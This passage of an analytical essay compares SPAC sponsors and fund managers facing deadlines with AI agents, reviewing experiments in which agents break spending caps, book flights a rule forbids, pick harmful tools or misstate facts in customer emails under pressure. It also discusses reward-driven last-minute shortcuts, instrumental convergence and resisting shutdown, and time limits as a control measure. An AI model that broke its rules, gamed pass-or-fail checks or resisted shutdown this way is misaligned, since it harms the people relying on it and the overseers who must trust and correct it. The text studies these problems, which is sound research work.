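The sponsor, owned by Ackman's Pershing Square funds, received no promote or other pay, according to Pershing Square Tontine Holdings. The funds paid $65 million for sponsor warrants and committed to a forward purchase of at least $1 billion. Public shareholders also had a reason not to redeem. Each share came with one-ninth of a warrant, and holders who kept their shares through a merger would receive at least another two-ninths, according to Renaissance Capital at the time of the IPO.

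Under these terms, the funds could have lost money on a mediocre merger that would have been profitable for an ordinary sponsor. If the shares had fallen by a fifth, to $16, the funds would have lost $200 million on the forward purchase. Their warrants were unlikely to be worth enough to offset that loss with the shares below the $20 issue price. An ordinary sponsor whose shares fell by the same proportion, from $10 to $8, would have gained $40 million. The funds had already spent the $65 million by July 2022, so they did better by liquidating than by closing a deal like that.

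Pershing Square Tontine Holdings liquidated. In *Pershing Square Tontine Holdings, Ltd. Releases Letter to Shareholders*, Ackman (2022) explained that the company had found no transaction that both met its criteria and could be completed. This fits the theory that a sponsor with no promote will turn down poor deals even on the last day. But it is Ackman's own account, and the company might have had no deal to turn down at the end. Few private companies are large enough for a $4 billion SPAC, and the SPAC market collapsed in 2022. Many sponsors with an ordinary promote also liquidated.

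A year earlier, in July 2021, the company's board had dropped a plan to buy a stake in Universal Music Group and passed the purchase agreement to other Pershing Square funds (Ackman, 2021). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had objected to parts of the deal. Because the board still had a year left and faced a regulator's objections, its decision is not evidence of the sponsor's standards near the deadline.

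### The Delaware rulings

Many SPACs are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears disputes between companies and their shareholders. Its best-known SPAC case concerns MultiPlan, a company that processes healthcare payments. In 2020 MultiPlan merged with Churchill Capital Corp III, a SPAC sponsored by the financier Michael Klein. Shareholders redeemed fewer than 8% of the shares. Soon afterwards, news broke that UnitedHealth, a major client, was developing its own substitute for MultiPlan's service. This put up to 35% of MultiPlan's future revenue at risk, and the shares fell sharply. Shareholders sued, alleging that Klein and MultiPlan's managers had hidden UnitedHealth's plans from them while they were deciding whether to redeem.

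In January 2022 Vice Chancellor Lori Will refused Klein's request to dismiss the case. She also denied him the protection of the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts normally defer to a board's decisions, so he would have had to show that the deal was entirely fair to shareholders. According to Feng and colleagues, she based this on the conflict between a sponsor who gains from a bad deal and shareholders who would be better off with no deal. The parties agreed to settle for $33.75 million that November, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing.

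At that stage a court asks only whether the shareholders' claims could conceivably succeed, so the ruling set a legal standard without deciding the facts. The ruling also had little to do with time running out, because the conflict the judge described exists from the day a SPAC lists. Churchill had gone public in February 2020 and announced the merger that July, with most of its two years left.

In January 2023, in *Delman v. GigAcquisitions3*, Will refused to dismiss a similar suit over a SPAC's merger with the electric vehicle maker Lightning eMotors. The shareholders alleged that the merger documents had valued each SPAC share at $10, although the SPAC had less than $6 per share in net cash. Two months later, in *Laidlaw v. GigAcquisitions2*, she let a suit against the sponsor of a sister SPAC proceed. These rulings depended on the sponsor's conflict of interest and on what shareholders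 knew when they chose whether to redeem. The rulings are good evidence that the conflict is serious enough to concern a court, but they don't show that sponsors accept worse deals as the deadline approaches.

### The SEC's disclosure rules

The SEC proposed new rules for SPACs in March 2022 and adopted a final version in January 2024. A SPAC must now tell investors at its IPO how long it has to find a merger and whether it can extend that time. It must also disclose the sponsor's pay and conflicts of interest, and how much the promote, the warrants and redemptions could dilute each share.

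When the SPAC proposes a merger, it must update much of this information and explain the reasons for the deal. If the law where the SPAC is incorporated requires its board to decide whether the merger is in shareholders' interests, the SPAC must report the board's decision. The target shares legal responsibility for the merger's registration documents, and neither company can use the safe harbour that protects established companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts. Shareholders must normally receive the merger documents at least 20 days before the vote.

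In Feng and colleagues' model, investors misjudge deals, and about 60% of their error comes from failing to make full use of terms that are already public. If such disclosure rules removed that part completely, investors in the model would redeem from more of the bad deals and earn the extra 7.45 points. Real disclosure will achieve less, since few investors read a long prospectus closely.

The rules do not change the sponsor's payoff, so they can improve late deals only by making more shareholders redeem their shares. Those redemptions do not stop a merger if the target waives its cash condition.

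## Experiments with AI agents under deadlines and performance pressure

A SPAC sponsor can look up the liquidation date, but an AI agent may be told at the start of a task that it has five minutes and get no further information about time. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which produces text piece by piece and has no built-in clock. We therefore need to know whether agents can tell that a deadline is approaching before we ask whether it makes them gamble or cut corners. Some experiments test this ability, and others test whether pressure to meet a target makes agents break rules. There is much less evidence on whether agents take bigger risks when they are behind.

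### Negotiating against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had to agree on several issues, such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each agent had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it. At each turn, an agent could accept the latest offer, propose another or walk away with a fallback option.

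Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the program deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, so a typical 93-word message used 37 seconds. The agents knew this rule. Those in the control group were told only the total time at the start, while the others also saw the seconds remaining at every turn.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, 97 of 300 pairs that saw the countdown reached a deal, compared with 12 of 300 control pairs. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but the odds that an agent accepted an offer of the same value were more than six times higher with the countdown.

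When the limit was five to nine messages rather than a set time, 495 of 500 pairs using the same model reached a deal, and in the other five an agent chose its fallback option. The control pairs with a time limit exchanged an average of 6.7 messages, so most of them had enough turns to agree but ran out of time.

In another version, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the same message at every turn, telling the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act urgently. Agents made more deals with this message than with the countdown. Because the message never changed, an agent could follow it without knowing how much time remained. The result suggests that the agents had trouble using the number of seconds left to make decisions, as well as trouble keeping count.

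Agents were also more likely to accept a given offer when the limit was longer, whereas in the SPAC search model more time makes the searcher choosier. The odds of acceptance were about five times as high with 360 seconds as with 240. This may be because the agents settle after a certain number of exchanges regardless of the time left, and the shorter limits cut them off first. The results without the speaking delay fit this explanation. With 120 seconds or more, practically every pair reached a deal with or without the countdown. With 30 seconds, 1% of control pairs reached a deal, compared with 84% of pairs that saw the countdown.

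How much the countdown helped depended on the model. Sehgal and colleagues tested ten configurations, and five showed a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4.1 did best, reaching a deal in 72% of negotiations, up from 45%. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exceeded 4%, which is too low to infer much about its sense of time. GPT-5 wrote so much private reasoning that it sent only about 2.5 messages per negotiation before time ran out.

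In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two other ways of helping three of the models. In one, they repeated the original time limit at every turn but didn't give the time remaining. In the other, they told the agent to estimate the elapsed and remaining time itself before acting. The table shows the change in the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, compared with control pairs from the same batch. The countdown has two figures because each batch included its own countdown group.

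| Model | Time limit repeated | Agent estimates the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 points | +12 points | +28 and +27 points |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 points | +34 points | +21 and +22 points |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 points | −2 points | +9 and +19 points |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time itself than when it was given the countdown, so it apparently could track time well enough when told to but did not do so unprompted. The instruction either did not help GPT-5-mini or made it do worse. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini pairs that estimated the time reached a deal in 21% to 60% of negotiations, depending on the time limit, compared with at least 95% for control pairs.

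The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people who heard the time limit only once would do better. It also differs from the SPAC case in who loses from a poor deal. Near-universal agreement under turn limits suggests that a typical deal was better for both sides than the fallback, and so that an agent that becomes less choosy near the deadline helps the person it represents. A SPAC sponsor who becomes less choosy may harm the shareholders. The analysis of acceptance doesn't account for how much time was left when each offer arrived, so it doesn't show whether an agent becomes willing to accept worse offers during a negotiation.

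### Tight and loose deadlines

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built simulated companies in which several agents share the work. They ran ten models in each simulation, three times under each set of conditions. Two of the simulations compare a tight deadline with a loose one.

In the first, an agent has to choose one of three other agents (a legal specialist, a commercial specialist or a generalist) to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Only the legal specialist can look up the company policies that reveal the contract's most serious flaw, but it quotes several days and mentions a backlog. With a 12-hour deadline, the choosing agent picked someone else in 23 of 30 runs. When Ma and colleagues relaxed the deadline in that agent's instructions, it picked someone else in only 6 of 30. The average score for spotting the flaw rose from 0.38 to 0.72 out of 1.

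Relaxing the deadline reduced wrong choices by 57 percentage points, more than any other change Ma and colleagues made. Adding a list of the reviewers' verified abilities, for instance, reduced them by 23 points.

Still, the agent's choice was not obviously a mistake given the information and instructions it had. The legal specialist's estimate was well over 12 hours, and the instructions made meeting the deadline the agent's main measure of performance, so it had to either risk missing the deadline or do without the right reviewer. The result resembles the SPAC search with two offers instead of eight, in which the sponsor accepts more harmful deals because the whole search is short. Because the agent makes one choice near the start, the experiment does not test how its standards change as the deadline approaches.

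The second comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. Agents pass along notes about a customer discount that nobody has approved, and one of them decides whether to email the customer. An email misstated the discount's status in 9 of 30 runs when the end of the quarter was 18 days away, and in 5 when it was 120 days away. But the agents also sent fewer emails with the later date, 13 instead of 21, so the share of sent emails with an error hardly changed (43% and 38%). Less time pressure seems to have made the agents more reluctant to email the customer, but not much more accurate when they did. Ma and colleagues also removed the urgent remarks from the meeting transcript when they moved the date, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline.

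### Performance targets and a spending cap

A third EAIR simulation varies the pressure to meet performance targets but does not compare deadlines. A customer contacts a company five times within twelve days, and a different agent handles each complaint. Each agent may pay the customer up to $20 without approval. The company's handbook caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces the cap. Another AI model plays the customer, who asks for compensation and does not mention earlier payments. Paying the customer raises the satisfaction score, which is a named target for two of the five agents.

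Under mild pressure, the agents broke the cap in 21 of 30 runs with payments that were each within an individual agent's limit. Under strong pressure, they did so in 26 of 30. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 30. The average total paid rose from $62.83 to $71.96, and agents checked the customer's payment history less often. Several models broke the cap every time under mild pressure, so strong pressure could not raise their rate.

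The strong-pressure version combined more demanding instructions, a dashboard showing consequences for missed targets, and warnings from a manager, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. Agents in this version faced a heavier penalty for missing their targets than those in the mild version, but they didn't start further behind. The difference is closer to changing a fund manager's risk of dismissal than to changing the fund's rank.

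The mild version already put the agents under a lot of time pressure. They had targets of six to ten minutes for resolving a complaint, and looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes. They met their targets only 7.3% of the time in both versions.

It is also unclear whether the agents knowingly broke the rule to reach their targets. Total payments exceeded the cap in 48 runs. The agent whose payment pushed the total over the cap could see the earlier total in 33 of them, but it had searched the company's policies in only 6 and explicitly acknowledged the cap in only one. Most of these agents may not have known the rule, although time pressure may be why they did not look it up. Ma and colleagues later changed the workflow's controls and ran the simulation another 20 times with one model, and the agents stayed within the cap every time.

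### When following the rule means failing

Some experiments put a rule in direct conflict with the agent's goal, so that ignorance of the rule can't explain a violation. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a rule against flying. The agent searches for trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, and books a flight as an exception. Given the same task without the urgent wording, the agent declines and explains that no permitted route would arrive in time.

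Jiang and Tang adapted three existing sets of agent tasks, including travel planning and website use, and added a medical scenario. They measured rule adherence as the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. The table gives the results for five older models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Rule adherence, low pressure | Rule adherence, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
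|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that agents give up safety because this helps them reach their goals. The figures for GPT-4o fit that account, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest fall in rule adherence, also reached fewer of its goals. The success measure is hard to interpret because it counts goals that agents reached by breaking rules and, on impossible tasks, well-explained refusals.

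Jiang and Tang also conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline in adherence to the rules, because capable models write better excuses. They had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 5, how far each agent's written reasoning justified breaking the rules. Scores ranged from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o itself. But Llama-3-70B scored 3.5, and its adherence fell less than Qwen3-8B's. The two models whose adherence fell most had also started much higher. Even under high pressure, they followed more of the rules than the other three did under low pressure.

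Asking agents to criticise their own plans before acting had little effect. It changed the fall in adherence from 0.166 to 0.180 for GPT-4o and from 0.130 to 0.122 for Qwen3-32B. Jiang and Tang had more success with a design that keeps urgent messages and reports of failed attempts away from the part of the agent that plans. This reduced the fall from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. The improvement suggests that signs of pressure affect agents' decisions, but these tasks combine deadlines with blocked options and emotional appeals, so the effect of deadlines alone is unknown.

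In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang lengthened the travel-planning task from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, without adding a deadline or urgent wording, and the agents satisfied fewer of the constraints. An agent close to its step limit has usually been working for a long time, so if it breaks more rules near the end, the cause may be the length of the task rather than the deadline. The SPAC studies have the same problem, because an old SPAC usually has little time left. Giving agents different step limits and comparing them at the same step would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of task length.

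*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) leaves agents no safe way to complete their tasks. Its 5,874 tasks combine 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, the prospect of more power, threats to the agent's survival, and cues about whether anyone is evaluating it. Each agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. It is told that either would complete the task and is explicitly warned what the harmful one would do. The safe tool then returns an error every time the agent uses it correctly.

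All the models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight chose the harmful tool more often as pressure rose from none to high. The overall rate under pressure reached 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the six kinds of pressure, including time, had an effect, but the overall rate combines them, so it doesn't measure the effect of deadlines alone.

The agents' choices also depended heavily on what the harmful tool was called. OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 15.8% of cases when its name made the harm obvious and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warning were the same. Refusing the tool meant certain failure for the agent, much as refusing the last offer does for a SPAC sponsor, so the high rates don't show how an agent would behave when a safe option might still work.

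### Passing the decision to a superior

Other experiments found leading models more cautious than people. For *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) wrote 200 short business dilemmas about hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. In each, a company rule conflicts with a business goal, and the employee can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. In a typical case, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a custom feature that its rules forbid.

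Each dilemma has a basic version and five others that each add a reason to break the rule, for 1,200 scenarios in all. One of the five adds a personal incentive. In the example, keeping the customer would let the employee meet a sales target, earn a bonus and almost certainly win promotion, while losing the customer would damage the employee's performance rating. A fund manager who needs a good second half of the year is in a similar position.

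Kawarada and colleagues tested seven models five times on 960 of the 1,200 scenarios. They also collected seven decisions on each of the 1,200 from people with work experience, 8,400 in total. The personal incentive nearly doubled the share of people who broke the rule, from 10.9% to 20.1%. Under the same incentive, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's smaller open model gpt-oss broke it in 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. GPT-5 also referred 31.3% of decisions to a superior in the basic version and between 54% and 72% with the added pressures.

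The smaller models Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule more often, in 68% to 76% of the basic cases, which had no added pressure. But Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 also broke it less often when there was a personal incentive. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid self-serving behaviour, and GPT-4.1's written explanations support this. One mentions the effect on the employee's reward but gives the risk to the organisation as the reason for following the rule.

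A model can't spend a bonus, so its refusal may show only that it can detect a conflict of interest in a story. But the human participants only imagined the bonus too, so the comparison is fairer than it first appears. The dilemmas were in Japanese, and most of the text was generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. People often disagreed about the right decision, so breaking a rule was not necessarily wrong in these dilemmas.

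Differences between the two tasks could explain why the leading models were cautious in GAIN while violations were frequent in EAIR. GAIN states the rule in the prompt, while an EAIR agent has to look it up in a handbook. GAIN also attaches no penalty to referring a decision upward. In the EAIR spending simulation, a request for approval takes eight simulated minutes, which equals or exceeds most of the agents' time targets. The models also differ, so a direct test would have to let the same models refer decisions upward without penalty in one version and with a delay in another.

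### Choosing risk from behind

Breaking a rule differs from taking a risk. An agent that overpays a customer by $10 gets a guaranteed benefit at someone else's expense, while a fund manager who raises tracking error accepts a wider range of outcomes in the hope of catching up. Only a few experiments with AI agents are relevant to risk-taking, and none of them gives agents portfolios and a league table, as Kirchler and colleagues did with finance professionals.

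Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people judge gains and losses. It predicts that people who see themselves as losing will choose riskier options than people who see themselves as ahead, even when the options are worth the same on average. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tests whether language models do the same. The models choose among three options in scenarios that suggest either a losing or a winning position. A further version removes the scenario and leaves only the mathematics of the choice.

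The study's author claims in the subtitle that prospect theory emerges in language models, and suggests that models acquire this pattern from human language, in which judgments about risk depend on context. If so, the words in a prompt could matter more than the agent's actual position. An agent told that its situation is desperate might gamble even when it is well placed to succeed, and one that sees only a low score might not. This kind of test also involves only a single choice in a described situation, whereas a trailing fund manager has watched a gap develop over months.

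*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play repeated gambling games with and without a goal in the prompt. In an investment version, each model played 800 games under each condition. The study reports a "moving-target rate", apparently the share of games in which a model changed its target. All six models had a higher rate when given a goal, by an average of 34.8 percentage points. For one model, the rate rose from 2.1% to 51.6%.

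Browne's investor takes less risk when close to the goal and puts everything in the safe asset after reaching it. An agent that raises its target each time it wins never reaches that point and remains behind by its own standard, so having a goal could make it keep taking risks with or without a deadline. But the comparison is only between games with a goal and games without one, so it does not test whether agents take more risk when they are behind, to catch up.

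*MemeEconomy* (2026) comes closest to a ranked contest. In it, agents from several developers compete for points called karma. The study divides each agent's average gain per round by the standard deviation of its gains, much as the M6 investment contest did with returns. The top three agents had ratios between 1.1 and 2.4. Those in ninth and tenth place, both versions of Google's Gemma, had ratios of 0.35 and 0.27.

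A low ratio can come from small gains as well as from unstable ones. If two agents' gains both vary by 10 points from round to round, but one earns 20 points on average and the other 3, their ratios are 2.0 and 0.3 even though they take equal risk. *MemeEconomy* reports that the lowest-ranked agents had less stable results, and attributes both the instability and the low scores to their harmful strategies. On that account, the risky strategy caused the poor rank, whereas the tournament hypothesis is that a poor rank causes risk-taking.

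In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players in a simplified AI development race choose a safe or an unsafe action each round. The unsafe action brings faster progress, so a player who has fallen behind could use it to catch up, but it raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback. The study's title describes the language models' policies as extreme and people's as more diverse. A model that nearly always makes the same choice has little room to respond to its position. The study's theoretical benchmark strategies also ignore position, since two always make the same choice and two copy the opponent's previous move.

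### What failure costs

Whether an agent that is behind should gamble depends on what it loses by failing. In the earlier models of hedge funds and SPACs, changing the payoff from failure was enough to make a cautious manager gamble or a sponsor refuse a bad deal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varies this payoff in a game where each group of AI agents must contribute enough money to reach a target within ten rounds. If the group falls short, a catastrophe follows with a probability that ranges from 0 to 100%, and the agents risk losing the money they kept.

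Five models each played ten games at 11 levels of risk, in groups made up of copies of the same model. When failure carries no risk, contributing wastes money. The table compares that case with the one in which failure makes catastrophe certain.

| Model | Groups reaching the target, no risk | Groups reaching the target, certain catastrophe | All risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
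| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Gemini and Grok reached the target even when missing it carried no risk of catastrophe. Qwen3-235B almost never reached it, even when missing it was certain to bring a catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Luna distinguished between no risk and some risk, but its groups reached the target in 60% of games when catastrophe was certain and 80% when it had a 10% chance. With only ten games at each level, that difference could easily be luck. These models seem to contribute or not out of habit more than in response to the consequences of failure.

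The final results don't show whether agents contributed more after their group fell behind, or only in the last rounds. Agents in a group that reached its target might have contributed their fair share from the start or made up a shortfall at the end. The researchers could distinguish these patterns by comparing contributions in each round between groups with the same shortfall but different numbers of rounds left.

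None of the experiments described here varies both an agent's standing and its remaining time. Chen and colleagues came closer with fund data by comparing leaders at different ranks in July and in December. With agents, researchers could assign both at random. For example, an agent could start at either 80% or 95% of a financial goal, with either one month or one year left. Browne's investor would take more risk at 80% than at 95%, and more with a month left than with a year. An agent that responds only to its standing would show only the first difference, and one that responds only to the deadline would show only the second. Each agent would also need to see how much time it has left, because Sehgal and colleagues' results suggest that it might otherwise lose track of the time and wrongly appear indifferent to the deadline.

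## Whether the findings carry over to AI agents with fixed deadlines

A SPAC's deadline protects investors from an endless search, whereas some AI researchers favour fixed terms for AI systems because a system with a short task has little use for money, computers or influence that would help it only later.

### The case for a fixed term

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable AI system might gather them whatever its goal is. It might also resist being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this argument the instrumental convergence thesis.

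Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replies that the thesis applies only to goals that concern the future. A translation program has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. Drexler argues that when a task is limited in scope and duration, gathering resources for later brings no net benefit and uses up resources the task needs. Training a system to be efficient would therefore tend to remove this behaviour. He thinks most practical tasks are limited in this way, and in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described current AI systems as working "in bounded time with bounded resources".

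Drexler also reports a difficulty that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised around 1990. A narrow goal can have an enormous subgoal, such as turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery to play the best possible game of chess.

A deadline prevents an agent from gathering resources first only if it arrives before the resources pay off. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to get extra computers, which make each remaining step 50% more productive. With 100 steps left, gathering first gives it the equivalent of 120 steps of work (80 × 1.5). With 40 steps left, gathering first gives it only 30 (20 × 1.5), so it does better to start on the task. The break-even point is 60 steps, and any term longer than that leaves the incentive in place. As the deadline approaches, the incentive to gather resources weakens, whereas the incentive to gamble grows in Browne's model of an investor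 with a goal.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved a more formal result for an idealised agent called BoMAI. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that earn more. It works in episodes and picks each action only to maximise its reward for the current episode. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers and types in the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The agent can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards for that episode are fixed, so gaining power outside the room wouldn't increase them.

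No real computer could run BoMAI, and the proof depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to learn how the world works, and it might come to treat the number stored in its computer's memory as the reward. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode, and assume that models that treat the stored number as the reward need more. Even then, the agent is only probably unambitious, and only after enough episodes. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the agent's behaviour before that point.

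In this design, the time limit only makes sure that each episode ends. The protection comes from the sealed room and from settling the rewards before the door opens. Today's agents send emails, change files and spend money while they work, so a deadline by itself protects people much less than this design does.

Developers use time limits anyway. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on the scope of a task, including a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The *Model Spec* also forbids agents from acquiring resources or creating sub-agents without authorisation, so OpenAI does not rely on the timer alone.

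### What an agent learns from short episodes

An agent that ignores everything after its episode ends has no reason to seek power for later use, but it also has no reason to avoid causing damage that appears later. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues pointed out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that such an agent could learn to take more risk as the end approaches. They illustrated the effect of time limits with several small simulations.

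In the simplest case, the agent can stay where it is or jump. Jumping earns 1 point but lands the agent in a trap that costs 1 point on each later step of the episode. The best strategy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the first penalty. An agent that jumps with three steps left earns 1 point and then loses 2.

Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the agent controlling the robot could see how much time remained, it learned to hop efficiently for most of the episode and then throw the robot forward just before the end, a "photo finish" that added some distance. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. An agent that couldn't see the time did not learn the final jump.

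The hopper's fall was close to certain and came too late to count, so the hopper wasn't gambling. This is more like a sponsor completing a bad merger than a fund manager making a bet. Another simulation does involve a gamble. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and the agent earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. At each step, it can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or try to overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode.

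The best choice depends on the distance and the time left. The next table gives the results for a car three places from the exit, assuming that the car stays where it was if an attempt to overtake fails without a crash.

| Steps left | Chance of arriving by always waiting | Best choice now | Chance of arriving with the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | Overtake | 51% |
| 4 | 31% | Overtake | 68% |
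| 5 | 50% | Wait | 77% |
| 6 | 66% | Wait | 85% |

Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust their risk to both the time and the distance. Those that couldn't see it learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position. The simulation varies standing and remaining time together, which the experiments on language models have not done. Its agents take the risk of overtaking because being stuck in the queue when time runs out scores zero, the same as a crash.

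A small change in the scoring can produce the opposite behaviour. In a third simulation, the agent moves around a grid with two goals worth 50 and 20 points, and loses 1 point for each move. An agent that can see the time goes to a goal if it can reach one within the three steps allowed. Otherwise it stays where it is, because moving would only lose points.

Pardo and colleagues also found a way to make agents take account of what happens after the time limit. When an episode runs out of time, the training program adds the estimated value of the agent's final position, as if the episode were continuing. In the jumping example, suppose each later step counts 1% less than the one before. Being in the trap for ever is then worth −100 points, and a jump on the last step is worth about −98 instead of +1. With this method, the hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to keep hopping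 for at least a million steps.

But this correction weakens the argument for fixed terms. An agent that counts what happens after the deadline has a reason to avoid leaving damage behind, but also a reason to finish with resources it could use later. Developers could instead deduct points for damage they find at the end and give no credit for later success. That would preserve more of the benefit of a fixed term, but the agent would still have no reason to avoid damage they miss.

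### Comparing the conditions

In the finance research, how much pressure a deadline creates depends on what the decision-maker gains by succeeding and by stopping, what they know, and what they can do. The table compares fund managers, SPAC sponsors and current AI agents on five conditions.

| Condition | Fund managers | SPAC sponsors | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for crossing a line | Partly, through bonuses and new money | Yes, if a merger closes | Yes, if scoring is pass or fail |
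| Nothing for an orderly stop | No, the fund keeps earning fees | Yes, apart from their reputation | Depends on training and scoring |
| Knowledge of the clock | Yes | Yes | Only reliable if someone supplies it |
| Knowledge of standing | Yes | Partly, since a target's quality is uncertain | Depends on the task |
| Freedom to choose risk | Yes, within the mandate | Limited by available targets and financing | Depends on tools and permissions |

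An AI agent that can see how much time it has left and is scored only as pass or fail is more like a SPAC sponsor than a fund manager, because it gets nothing for stopping in an orderly way. Evidence from fund managers is of little use for predicting how people behave when they get nothing for stopping that way.

### Agents without fees or careers

An AI agent has no bonus to spend or career to protect, so the comparison with fund managers may seem to fail. Drexler makes the related argument that we should not equate reinforcement learning systems with agents that seek reward. Unlike a bonus that a manager wants, the reward in training is a number that a program uses to adjust the system.

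The hopper had no career either, but it learned to jump at the end because training strengthened the actions that had led to high scores. A language model could acquire a similar habit, without wanting anything, if its developers trained it on tasks with a time limit and a pass-or-fail check, and if last-minute shortcuts sometimes passed.

Scoring of this kind is common in tests of agents. Jiang and Tang criticise widely used benchmarks for counting a run as successful whenever the agent reaches its goal, regardless of how. Developers who train or select models on such scores may unintentionally reward shortcuts. Jiang and Tang also suspect that agents under pressure treat a justified refusal as a failure, though their experiments don't trace this to training.

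AI agents may take even more risk before a deadline than fund managers do, because they have no career to protect. Fear of dismissal and the hope of future fees can both restrain a manager, but an agent that learns from separate episodes has neither, so it is closer to a manager who plans to leave at the end of the year.

This reply shows only that training could create the payoffs of a sponsor or a departing manager. Developers can also train for orderly stopping, and there is some sign that they have succeeded. *Task budgets*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature that limits how much work its Claude models do, warns that if a budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, attempt a much smaller version or stop early with a partial result. These responses are the opposite of gambling, but the documentation gives no figures. An agent that sees at the start that its budget is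 too small is also in a different position from one that falls behind near the end.

### What an agent knows and can do

Sehgal and colleagues found in their negotiations that language models often handle a deadline badly unless someone tells them how much time is left. Anthropic's feature gives Claude a running count of how much of its task budget remains, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some commercial agents therefore now have a signal that the end is near, though it measures work rather than hours.

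Hiding the countdown might prevent last-minute risk-taking, but it could also lead an agent to start tasks it can't finish. Pardo and colleagues' agents learned the final jump only when they could see the time. But in the grid, the agent without a clock set off for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time. A real agent that did the same could stop halfway through a change to a customer's files. Hiding the time may also not work. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes infer the time from other clues, such as how far it has travelled, and if every episode has the same length, it can count its steps.

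Agents' knowledge of their standing varies more. A coding agent that can run tests knows how many its program still fails. An agent writing a market analysis has no such score and may think it is doing well when it isn't. Developers could withhold progress scores to avoid the kind of reaction that finance professionals had to a league table, but that would also make it harder for the agent to recognise when to stop.

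Developers and users can control an agent's freedom to choose risk more directly than the other conditions. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that has to book a business trip to London first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm them. If software enforces the budget, a rushed agent can waste at most $4,000. An agent with the same 24 hours and permission to delete a company's customer records could do far more harm. Limits on tools and spending work like a fund's investment mandate, except that software can block a forbidden action before it happens.

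### Credit for stopping

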